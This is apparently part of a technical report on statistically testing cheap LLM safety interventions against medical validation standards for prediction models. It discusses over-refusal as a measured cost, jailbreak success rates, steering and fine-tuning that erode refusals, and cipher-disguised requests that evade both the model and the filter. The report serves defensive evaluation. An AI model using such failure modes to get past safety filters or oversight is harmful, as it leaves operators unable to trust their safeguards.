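The older method is latent adversarial training on thousands of harmful prompts. On Llama 3, the tuned model answered 27 of 1,000 test prompts, compared with four for the older method. Le and colleagues present this as better calibration between safety and helpfulness, but both rates are very low. Without a figure for the untouched model on the same prompts, we can't tell how much of the low answer rate the tuning caused. The tuned and untouched models both answered 99% of a set of plainly harmless requests, so a test with only easy requests would have shown no problem.

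The Qwen result is more informative. Merzouk and colleagues call 66% "close" to the untouched model's 53%. If the two rates came from separate samples of 1,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be 8.7 to 17.3 percentage points. Both models received the same prompts, so the exact interval depends on how many prompts changed from one verdict to the other, but even in the least favourable case it is 7.5 to 18.5 points. The choice of test prompts is therefore very unlikely to explain the increase, although the interval doesn't account for differences between training runs.

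The number of answered prompts falls from 470 to 340, a loss of more than a quarter, so "close" is hard to defend. The paper's appendix more frankly describes the increase in refusals as "a real cost". The comparison with the older method does support the paper's narrower claim that the tuned model doesn't refuse indiscriminately.

### Lost ability and unexpected effects on safety

A model can also comply with a request but answer it badly. The next table gives Le and colleagues' scores, out of 100, for Llama 3. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge exam, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MT-Bench grades conversations with a follow-up question.

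| Version of Llama 3 8B | MMLU | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 63.0 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Personality tuning | 61.4 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Heavier personality tuning | 60.7 | 66.0 | 46.7 |
| Older method | 61.3 | 45.8 | 76.3 |

The paper gives the worst loss from personality tuning as 0.9%, but this table shows a loss of six points on MT-Bench. Heavier tuning lowered the attack success rate from 5% to 1% on direct requests and from 6% to 3% under TAP, but the MT-Bench score fell another 27 points. MMLU scores hardly changed in any version, so they are a poor warning sign of lost helpfulness. Mistral 7B shows a similar pattern after personality tuning. Its MMLU score stayed at 61, but its score for predicting the last word of a passage fell from 68 to 59.

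Steering vectors can also reduce abilities that weren't checked during tuning. Raj chose settings that kept the loss of ability on three tests within three points, then measured two other abilities. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases, so the average is better evidence than any single case. Most of these vectors targeted behaviours other than refusal.

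Side effects can also be worse in other languages. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, the mean-difference vector's effect on the smaller model stayed the same, but the drop in how well answers addressed the question grew from 0.27 to 0.61 on a two-point scale. They also found that stronger steering generally caused larger side effects.

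A steering vector meant for another purpose can also change a model's safety. Li and colleagues found that vectors for personality traits and opinions raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the vector and the model. Vectors that made a model refuse harmful requests more often could also make it refuse harmless ones more often. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), the average rate of refusing harmless requests over seven kinds of test rose from 1.5% to 12.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 9.0% to 26.8% on Qwen 2.5 14B. An operator who already steers a model's tone or persona should therefore test the safety intervention with that steering switched on.

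Li and Kasneci repair such vectors by searching for the part that weakens refusal and removing it. The search has to keep the vector's intended effect and avoid adding false refusals. For one vector on Llama 3.1, dropping both requirements lowered the attack success rate by a further 2.3 points but raised false refusals by 52 points. A team that chooses its settings only by the number of harmful answers could easily accept a similar rise in false refusals without noticing it.

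### Showing that a loss is small

Zhang and colleagues write that the one-shot patch "comes at no cost to utility". Nearly unchanged scores are encouraging, but no test can show that a loss is exactly zero. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) states that "Failure to detect a difference is not equivalence." A small enough test will miss almost any loss, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that nothing was lost.

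A non-inferiority test asks whether the loss is smaller than a margin, the largest loss that the team is willing to accept. For over-refusal, let Δ be the increase in the refusal rate on harmless prompts. The intervention passes if

upper 95% limit on Δ < margin

The limit is one-sided, so an intervention whose true increase equals the margin has about a 5% chance of passing.

According to *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), the margin is the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, and the team has to set it before seeing the data. One way to choose it is to compare the number of harmful answers the intervention prevents with the number of harmless requests it might refuse. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and 10,000 harmless ones that look suspicious. Lowering the failure rate from 2% to 1% prevents ten harmful answers a day. A margin of three points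 would allow up to 300 extra refusals a day, or 30 for each harmful answer prevented. That may be acceptable for a service whose users could do serious damage, but not for a medical helpline.

Other ways of setting the margin are less suitable for safety. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) uses a standard rule that the new method must keep at least half of an established method's effect. If full safety retraining lowered a failure rate from 20% to 2%, that rule would accept a lightly tuned patch that left it at 11%. The paper also sets a minimum margin based on measurement noise. Smaller tests are noisier, so a team can get a looser margin by testing less. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of three points and discloses that it was "chosen after seeing the data". A margin chosen that way can always be made just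 wide enough for the method to pass.

As with failure rates, the test needs far fewer prompts if both models receive the same ones. Let b be the number of prompts that only the new model refuses, c the number that only the old model refuses, and n the total. Then

Δ = (b − c)/n, with standard error √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Suppose a team sets a margin of three points. On its development set, the verdict changed for 10% of the harmless prompts, and it expects a true increase of about one point. For an 80% chance of passing, it needs

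n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.10 / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 1,550

With a separate sample for each model and refusal rates near 53%, it would need about 7,700 prompts per model.

The team tests 1,600 prompts. The new model refuses 90 that the old one answered and answers 70 that the old one refused. The refusal rate rises by 20/1,600, or 1.25 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.79 points. The upper limit is 1.25 + 1.645 × 0.79, or 2.55 points, so the intervention passes, though it would have failed with a margin of two points.

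McNemar's exact test checks the same counts for a net change. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 90 to 70 would occur about 13% of the time. A team that ran only this test would report no significant difference, although the data are compatible with an increase of 2.5 points.

The sample size needed depends heavily on the share of verdicts that change. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates how many questions it takes to show that compression changes a model's accuracy by less than two points. It takes 2,164 questions on MMLU but only 749 on GPQA, a harder exam, because fewer answers change there. Random sampling also changes some verdicts, and a team can measure how many by running the untouched model twice.

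By the same arithmetic, Raj's one-point limit on lost ability is strict enough to fail a setting with no real loss. If steering changed 6% of the answers to 1,500 questions, equally in both directions, the lower limit on the change would be about −1.04 points. By contrast, personality tuning on Qwen3-8B causes a large increase in over-refusal. Even with as few changed verdicts as possible, the upper limit on the increase is almost 15 points, so the tuned model would fail with any smaller margin.

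A team usually requires an intervention to pass both a safety test and a helpfulness test. Requiring both doesn't increase the chance of approving an intervention that should fail, but it makes good ones fail more often. If a good intervention has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has only a 64% chance of passing both. Raising the chance to 90% per test increases the chance of passing both to 81%, but requires about 40% more prompts in the helpfulness test.

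## What medicine requires of a prediction model before use

Hospitals often have to decide whether to rely on a clinical prediction model that someone else built and tested. Such a model uses facts about a patient, such as age, temperature and blood results, to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition or will develop it. Medical researchers expect the model to pass a series of tests before doctors act on its estimates. Many of these tests also suit a safety intervention tuned on very little data.

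### From development to routine use

Developers first build the model from the records of past patients. Some of its accuracy on those records comes from chance patterns that other patients won't share. Developers estimate how much through internal validation, usually with a resampling method called the bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the original records, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They repeat the whole model-building process on this new set, then subtract the new model's accuracy on the original records from its accuracy on the new set. The average difference over a few hundred repeats is called the optimism. If the original model scores 0.85 on the original records and the optimism is 0.04, the corrected score is 0.81.

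External validation tests the finished model on data from a different place, time or population. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) stress that the model must be tested as it stands, because refitting it to a new hospital's data produces a different model. They also prefer to test it on patients who differ somewhat from the original ones, because a model that works in varied settings is more likely to work in untested ones.

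An accurate model can still fail to help anyone, for example if doctors ignore its warnings or already know what it predicts. The next stage therefore compares care with and without the model, ideally in a randomized trial. In one such trial, published by Tarabichi and colleagues in 2022, sepsis warnings sent to emergency department doctors and pharmacists led to faster antibiotic treatment. After this stage, a hospital monitors the model for as long as it is in use.

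Researchers judge a model's accuracy by two main properties, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model separates patients who develop the condition from those who don't. Researchers usually measure it with the AUC, also called the c-statistic, which is the chance that a random patient who develops the condition scores higher than a random patient who doesn't. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match how often the condition occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will develop the condition.

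A model can do well on either discrimination or calibration and badly on the other. If a programming error halved every predicted risk, the order of the patients would stay the same and so would the AUC, but doctors would read a 40% risk as 20%. The ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E) would reveal the error by being 2 instead of 1. The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are too extreme. It should also be 1, and it typically falls below 1 when a model has overfitted its development data.

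### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's severe reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company built and validated the first version on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021.

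In that year, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation covering 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The data included 2,552 cases of sepsis, too many for an unlucky sample to explain the gap.

Most of the explanation seems to lie in the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the clinically meaningful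 one.

The team also tested the model as an alarm, at a score threshold within Epic's recommended range. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709. To judge whether such an alarm is worth having, researchers calculate its net benefit:

net benefit = share of patients correctly flagged − w × share wrongly flagged

The weight w is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of one caught case. The net benefit is 2.2% − w × 15.9%, which is positive only if w is below about 0.14. This means the hospital would have to be willing to examine about seven patients without sepsis to find one with it. Even that overstates the benefit, since only 183 of the caught patients had not received timely antibiotics. If only those patients benefit, there are about 37 other alerts for each of them.

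Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold and had skipped the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before switching the model on. The objection about the threshold applies to the alert counts, but it can't explain the AUC, which doesn't depend on any single threshold. The objection about tuning is more substantial, because it means Michigan didn't test the product as Epic intended hospitals to use it.

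Later studies of the first version gave mixed results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. In 2024, another Michigan team tested the model using only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or tests, and it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The model had apparently been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, much as the probes in Fomin's tests had learned to recognize which collection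 a prompt came from.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, using the scores it produced in live operation. The table gives the AUC, the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and the share of patients flagged at that threshold who had sepsis.

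| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. This time the developer's figures, 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, also agree reasonably well with the independent ones. But a hospital can't copy another hospital's settings. Michigan had to lower its threshold to 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

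The results also depend on what the researchers count. The AUCs in the table are based on one case per hospital stay. When Wong and colleagues treated every score as a separate prediction about the rest of the stay, the AUCs fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. They also followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The model gives no reliable warning for those patients, so a hospital should count them as missed.

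All four systems had already fine-tuned the model, so the study doesn't show how it performs without tuning. The study also didn't measure whether the model improved patients' outcomes. Epic says that by August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

### How many events a validation study needs

In this literature, an event is a patient who has the outcome. The number of events matters more than the number of patients, because a study of 10,000 people in which only three fell ill provides little evidence of how well a model recognizes illness. Collins and colleagues mention a published validation study that had a single event and reported a perfect AUC of 1.00, with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

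To find how many events (patients who develop the disease) a validation study needs, researchers tested six published models of heart disease and diabetes risk on the records of more than two million patients from British general practices. They treated each model's performance on all the relevant records as its true performance. They then drew 10,000 random samples at each of 12 sizes, from 5 events to 1,000, and measured how far the results differed from the true performance. They concluded that a validation study needs at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Just under half of the studies in an earlier review had fewer than 100.

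*External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) showed by simulation that such rules can still leave a lot of uncertainty. One example is a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, which 22% of the patients had. With 100 events, the 95% interval for the calibration slope was on average 0.46 wide, so a perfectly calibrated model might get an interval from roughly 0.8 to 1.2. With 200 events, the width was 0.33. Narrowing it to 0.2 took 531 events among 2,430 patients, though 85 events were enough to measure the AUC to within about 0.05. These numbers also depend on how widely the predicted risks vary, which no fixed count of events takes into account.

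Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, therefore start from the precision that the researchers want. Their example is a model that predicts which adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, which about 43% of them do. Suppose the researchers want the 95% interval for O/E to be 0.22 wide, from about 0.90 to 1.12. If the model is well calibrated, the standard error of the logarithm of O/E is

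SE = √[(1 − φ) / (nφ)]

where φ is the share of patients with the outcome and n is the number of patients. The interval runs from e^(−1.96 × SE) to e^(1.96 × SE), so a width of 0.22 requires an SE of 0.056. Solving for n gives

n = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²) = 0.57 / (0.43 × 0.056²) ≈ 423 patients

About 182 of them would deteriorate. The researchers repeat this calculation for each measure they care about and use the largest sample size. For this model, the AUC requires 347 patients and the calibration slope requires 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate, so the study needs at least 949. Narrowing the slope's interval from 0.3 to 0.2 would raise the minimum to 2,137. Riley and colleagues doubt that the extra precision would justify the larger sample.

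### Leaving out one hospital at a time

A developer with data from several hospitals can get some evidence of how a model will perform at new ones before any outside test. In internal-external cross-validation, the developer leaves out each hospital in turn, builds the model on the rest, and tests it on the one left out. The final model uses the data from all the hospitals. Ordinary resampling mixes patients from every hospital in both building and testing, so it can't show how the model performs at a hospital that contributed no data. A developer can apply the same design to a safety intervention by leaving out each request family in turn.

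The spread between hospitals is as informative as the average. Wong and colleagues' four systems weren't left out in this way, since each fine-tuned the model on its own patients, but their results show how much a spread can matter. The 95% interval for each AUC extends only about 0.01 either way, because each system had more than a thousand cases of sepsis. The four AUCs average 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.046. If the systems were a random sample, and results across systems followed a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval for the next one would be

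0.87 ± 3.18 × 0.046 × √(1 + 1/4) = 0.87 ± 0.16

The 3.18 is large because four results give only a rough estimate of the spread. The score at the next system could therefore be anywhere from 0.71 to perfect, even though the study included more than 200,000 encounters. More patients from the same four systems would hardly narrow that range.

Ben Van Calster and colleagues stated the general conclusion in the title of a 2023 article, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. A validation result applies to a particular place and period, because patients differ between hospitals, laboratories measure things differently, and treatment changes over the years. Using a model can also change the data. Wong and colleagues note that alerts may lead doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, which form part of the definition of sepsis, so an alert can make a patient more likely to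 meet the definition and the prediction more likely to appear correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to the new version, which is some reassurance.

### Reporting, bias and planned changes

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist of what authors should report when they study a prediction model. It covers where the data came from, who the patients were, how the authors defined the outcome, built the model and handled missing data, and how well the model performed, including in different groups of patients. Its predecessor already included calibration results and, as Riley and colleagues point out, an explanation of how the authors arrived at their sample size. A 2025 extension, TRIPOD-LLM, covers studies that use large language models.

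PROBAST+AI, also from 2025, is for people who review such studies. It has separate questions about building and evaluating a model, and covers the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. The reviewer judges whether a flaw in any of these could have distorted the results. Reporting a flaw doesn't remove it, so a study can report every item in TRIPOD+AI and still have a high risk of bias.

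A reviewer who applied the same questions to the papers on the safety interventions covered in this report would find problems in most of these areas. The problems include unrepresentative benchmark requests, imperfect graders, and the use of HarmBench to choose a version of personality tuning.

Regulators add rules for models that change after approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software that counts as a medical device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) contains its current recommendations on planned changes. A manufacturer can include a plan in its original application that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need to apply again for changes the plan covers.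 Other changes may still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance is not legally binding.

The FDA has not decided how to regulate devices built on generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on the subject, which Lenz (2026) summarizes in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The agency is considering an approach modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. A device would first be tested on benchmarks and then evaluated clinically, which might mean using past patients' data, running the device silently alongside normal care, or following patients in a new study. The agency asks for advice on sample sizes. It also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, though Lenz says it has been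 reluctant to do this in practice.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither guidance nor a proposal for new policy. By November it had drawn more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

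### What carries over to safety interventions

Safety interventions can be tested in almost the same way, by leaving whole request families, languages and base models out of development instead of hospitals. The warning about settings also applies. A refusal vector's strength or a guard model's threshold may need to differ between services as much as the sepsis score did between Michigan and Emory.

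The Epic case is a good argument for testing safety interventions independently too. The first version's weaknesses became clear when people outside the company used a different definition of sepsis. Outside testing confirmed the second version's results, which gives hospitals more reason to trust Epic's figures than the figures alone would. The results for the one-shot patch come from its inventors, and the two papers on personality tuning share several authors. A test by a team that had no part in either method, using its own requests and grader, would be stronger evidence than another benchmark from the same groups.

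Full reporting takes little effort and should carry over completely. An operator could also borrow the idea of a change plan. If it reapplies the one-shot patch whenever a customer fine-tunes a model, its plan could cover new customer data on the same base model and name the tests that each patched model must pass. A switch to a new base model would fall outside the plan and require the full set of tests again. Similarly, the law firm Katten says in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* that medical device manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own.

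The bootstrap is less useful. With a single tuning example, every resample is the same example. With 66 personality statements, a team could resample the statements, retrain, and measure each model's failure rate on the development requests to get some idea of how much the result depends on the choice of statements. But a resample contains on average only about 42 different statements, so it tests a somewhat less varied tuning set than the real one. Collecting new statements is better where possible.

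Medicine's event-count targets don't suit safety tests in which failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a team would need about 100,000 requests to observe 100 harmful answers, and could then estimate the rate as between about 0.08% and 0.12%. Matching the precision of Riley and colleagues' O/E example would take about 318,000 requests. Medical researchers want that precision because doctors act on the predicted risk itself. A safety team usually only has to show that the rate is below a limit, and about 3,000 independent requests without a failure are enough to rule out a rate of 0.1% or more.

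The medical rule is still a good guide for quantities where a team can collect plenty of events, such as a grader's sensitivity. If people label 100 answers as harmful and the grader catches 82 of them, the 95% interval extends about 7.5 percentage points either way. With 200 such answers and the same catch rate, it extends about 5.3 points. Over-refusal on suspicious-looking prompts is also common enough to measure this way.

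Calibration matters only for interventions that output a score. A guard model or a probe might output a 90% probability that a request is harmful, and an operator who weighs that probability against the downside of a refusal needs it to be accurate. The one-shot patch, personality tuning and a refusal vector change the answers without producing a probability to calibrate.

The biggest difference from medicine is that some users deliberately try to defeat a safety intervention, while patients don't try to fool the sepsis model. A hospital's patients change over months or years, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model, but a jailbreak posted online can raise a language model's failure rate within a day. Even broad external validation therefore has to be combined with attacks by people trying to make the intervention fail, and the results will probably go out of date sooner than they would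 in medicine.

Silent testing is easier for a language model than for a sepsis alarm. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis model silently on the same patients, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. If the operator's privacy rules allow, a language model's operator can send copies of live requests to the modified model while users still see the old model's answers. This works well for the first message of a conversation. After that, the user is replying to the old model, so the test can't show how the conversation would have gone with the modified model.

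Monitoring by random sampling is much harder. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, a thousand of them harmful, and fails on 0.1% of the harmful ones, so it gives one harmful answer a day. Reviewers who read 1,000 random conversations daily would find a harmful answer about once every three years. They would have to concentrate on conversations that a grader flags or users report, and would miss any failure that is neither flagged nor reported.

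## A staged test plan with numbers

The following plan is a proposal that no standards body has adopted. It applies the preceding results to the decision whether to deploy a cheaply tuned safety intervention. Other reasonable choices would give different numbers.

### Three levels of harm

Before the first stage, the team writes down its claim and estimates how much damage a harmful answer could do. The table uses three levels of damage, with tolerable failure rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.001%. These rates are examples, and an operator should work out its own.

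| Stage | 1%, such as insulting text | 0.1%, such as help with stalking | 0.001%, such as help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tuning | 29 new tuning sets | 59 new tuning sets | 59 new tuning sets |
| Sealed test, no failures allowed | 600 requests in 60 families | 5,700 requests in 570 families | About 570,000 requests in 57,000 families, which is impractical |
| Held-out families | 31 families of 46 requests | 62 families of 46 requests | 62 families of 46 requests, only to find failures |
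| Adversarial campaigns | 3 | 5 | Repeated for as long as the model is in use, by subject specialists |
| Independent test | 600 new requests | 5,700 new requests and 5 campaigns | Review of all the evidence and safeguards |
| Limited release | Until 300 harmful requests have arrived | Until 3,000 have arrived | Only behind other safeguards |
| Monitoring | 600 new requests each quarter | 5,700 new requests each quarter | As for 0.1%, with shutdown after any failure |
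| Claim after passing | Below 1% on the stated source | Below 0.1% on the stated source | No claim about the failure rate |

The sealed tests use many small families because extra requests from the same family add less evidence than requests from new ones. Suppose a test has 60 families of 50 requests, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1. The total of 3,000 requests is then divided by 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, which makes it worth about 508 independent requests. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.6%, too high to rule out a rate of 0.1%. The beta-binomial model that Kaur prefers gives about 0.3%, still three times too high. A bound of 0.1% would hold only for the average over those same 60 families, with requests drawn independently within each.

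With ten requests per family instead of 50, the same 60 families provide about as much information as 316 independent requests. This uses 80% fewer requests, loses 38% of the information, and still supports a bound of 0.9%. These figures depend heavily on the correlation. If it were 0.3, the 600 requests would provide only as much information as 162 independent ones, and the bound would be 1.8%.

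### What happens at each stage

The team itself collects 29 or 59 new tuning sets, runs the whole procedure on each, and tests every resulting model on the same 330 development requests. It stops if any model gives more than ten harmful answers at the 1% level, more than three at the 0.1% level, or any at the 0.001% level. Otherwise, it can say with 95% confidence that at most 10% of new tuning sets (5% with 59 sets) would produce a model that does worse on those requests than the worst one it tested. It then picks one model to deploy. A team that has downloaded a finished model and will never retune it can skip this stage.

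For the sealed test, someone who took no part in the tuning holds the requests and sends each one once. Two people read every answer. At a minute per answer, each reader needs 10 hours for 600 answers or 95 hours for 5,700. One confirmed harmful answer stops the process. The team also sends about 1,600 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to the old and new models, and stops if over-refusal could have risen by more than the margin it set beforehand. If the new model passes, the team may claim a failure rate below the limit on requests from its written source.

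A model whose true failure rate is a tenth of the limit would still fail this test about a third of the time. At the 1% level, the team can instead plan for 900 requests in 90 families and allow one failure, as long as it decides this in advance.

The team draws 31 or 62 held-out families at random from a written list that combines harm categories, languages, formats and attack methods. People fluent in each language write the requests and read the answers. The model passes a family if it fails at most one of 46 requests, which rules out a failure rate of 10% or more in that family. With 29 requests per family and no failures allowed, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% in every family would have an 83% chance of failing at least one of 62 families. With 46 requests and one failure allowed, that chance is 6%.

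Two failures in the same family stop the process. If every family passes, the team can say that at most 10% of the listed families (5% with 62 families) have a failure rate of 10% or more. This claim is much weaker than the sealed test's, but it covers kinds of request that had no influence on the tuning.

Skilled testers who know how the intervention works then try to break the model in independent campaigns. If their control campaigns match the earlier example, with ten successes out of ten against the vulnerable model and none out of ten against the acceptable one, each failed campaign against the new model provides at least about 1.5 bits of evidence. Three failed campaigns divide the odds that the new model is too risky by about 23, and five divide them by about 187. If the controls separate the two models less cleanly, the team needs more campaigns. If a campaign succeeds and a second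 tester can reproduce the result, the team repairs the model and repeats the sealed test with new requests. If all the campaigns fail, the team may claim only that testers with a stated level of skill and a stated amount of time didn't break the model.

An outside group with no stake in the method should read the plan before anyone opens the sealed set. In Kaur's view, the distinctive job of such a group is to judge whether the design can support the claim. The group later runs its own requests with its own readers. Since the model has already passed one clean test, the group can allow two failures in 600 requests, or one in 5,700, but more failures stop the release. Pooled with the sealed test, results within those limits still support the claim for the two sources combined.

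The operator then releases the model to a small share of its users. If one message in a thousand is harmful, 300 harmful requests will arrive in about 300,000 messages, and 3,000 in about three million. People check the model's answer to every harmful request the grader finds. The operator switches the model off if they have confirmed seven failures by that point, because a model exactly at the limit would have only about a 3% chance of producing seven or more. If they have confirmed no failures, the operator can extend its claim to the harmful requests it detected in live traffic over that period.

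After full release, the operator should send a fresh set of test requests through the live service every quarter, and also check flagged conversations and users' reports. One confirmed failure in a quarterly test suspends the claim until a larger test settles whether it holds. The claim also lapses if the operator skips a quarterly test.

### Why request tests can't certify 0.001%

Testing requests alone isn't a practical way to show that the failure rate is below 0.001%. That would take 299,572 independent requests without a failure, or about 570,000 if they come in families of ten. A computer can generate that many answers, but nobody can write 57,000 different families of requests about biological weapons, and two people would each need about 9,500 hours to read the answers. An average over random requests would also be the wrong measure of the risk from attackers, who choose requests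 that work.

For such a category, Kaur recommends that evaluators say that clean tests can't certify it at a feasible scale, and name the other evidence they are relying on. Testing can still reveal failures. For distinguishing a rate of 0.001% from half that, one harmful answer in a 520-request test provides about 266 times as much evidence as a clean result.

The best alternative evidence would be that the model can't help much even when it doesn't refuse. Specialists can test this on a copy whose refusals the team has removed. If they get no further with the copy than with a search engine, a missed refusal does little damage. If the copy does help them, the operator has to rely on safeguards outside the model: a separate filter on requests and answers, identity checks for users who need sensitive material, limits on repeated attempts, and staff who can shut the service down. An operator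 who can't provide these shouldn't offer the model for that use.

A filter can make the required amount of testing look achievable. If the model fails on fewer than 0.1% of requests and the filter misses fewer than 1% of those failures, harmful answers get through on fewer than 0.001% of requests. To show both rates at 95% confidence overall, the team could test each at 97.5%. That takes about 7,000 requests in families of ten with no failures, plus 368 independent harmful answers, all blocked by the filter.

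The right 368 answers are hard to find because they should resemble the ones the model gives when it fails on the stated source, and a model that passes the first test fails very rarely. Answers from jailbreaks or from an unsafe copy of the model may be easier for the filter to catch. An attack that disguises a request in cipher could also get past both the model and the filter. The calculation therefore supports an argument for release but doesn't guarantee safety.

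### Personality tuning on Qwen3-8B

The table compares the work published by Merzouk and colleagues with the plan at the 1% level. Gaps are expected because the group wrote a research paper, not an application for approval to deploy.

| Stage | What they did | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tuning | Eight runs on the same 66 statements | New sets of statements |
| Sealed test | HarmBench's direct requests, scored by a model | Requests that influenced no choices; human readers |
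| Over-refusal | 1,000 suspicious-looking prompts | A margin set in advance |
| Held-out families | Five kinds of jailbreak; two other base models | Other languages, long documents, conversations of several turns, tools |
| Adversarial campaigns | Two automated attacks aimed directly at the tuned model | An attack designed around the questionnaire; control campaigns |
| Independent test | Public code | Results from an unconnected team |
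| Release and monitoring | None | Both stages |

The gap in the sealed test matters most. The team compared eight types of tuning set on HarmBench, following each over many training steps. Suppose this produced 240 candidate models, all listed in advance, and the chosen one gave no harmful answers to 400 independent requests. Even with a perfect grader, the bound would be (5.5 + 3.0)/400, or 2.1%. If a single model had been fixed beforehand, the same result would give a bound of 0.7%.

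One of the paper's checks suggests that the method might not pass. The model retrained without the sentence about declining questions had an attack success rate of 4%, which the paper describes as within normal variation between runs. If the test covered 400 requests, that is 16 harmful answers, and the lower 95% limit on the rate is 2.5%. If runs normally vary that much, some would far exceed the 1% level. The grader may have counted some harmless answers as harmful, so people would have to read all 16 to check.

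The 13-point rise in over-refusal is a second obstacle, since it far exceeds the three-point margin used earlier.

The published evidence is enough to say that personality tuning greatly reduces attack success rates on HarmBench for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but not yet enough to claim a failure rate below 1% for any source of requests. Because the code is public and training takes minutes, an outside team could tune the model and generate answers to 600 new requests within a day, then have two people read the answers. If several are harmful, the team can skip the later stages.

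### When to test again

A result applies only to the exact configuration tested, so a new base model has to go through every stage again. A new language needs its own sealed test, and a new tool needs new campaigns and families in which the harmful instruction arrives through that tool. If the operator changes the system prompt, the sampling settings or any steering, it should repeat the sealed test with fresh requests. When someone publishes a new jailbreak, the team can treat it as a new family and run 46 requests.

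After any further fine-tuning, the model needs at least the sealed test, the held-out families and one campaign, even if the new data look harmless. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained chat models to prefer safe answers and then trained them further on harmless everyday instructions. The share of harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 requests rose from 0.06% to 75.4% for a Mistral model and from 7.6% to 48.5% for Vicuna, another open model.

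The 0.06% is an average over three runs, so it corresponds to one harmful answer in 1,560. A model with that rate would probably have passed the sealed test at the 1% level, and the operator could not have told from the result what a little more training could do.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training on ordinary harmless data reduced safety comparatively little in their setting, but that some harmless data can still weaken refusals broadly. The new model therefore needs testing even if the new data has been checked for harmful content.

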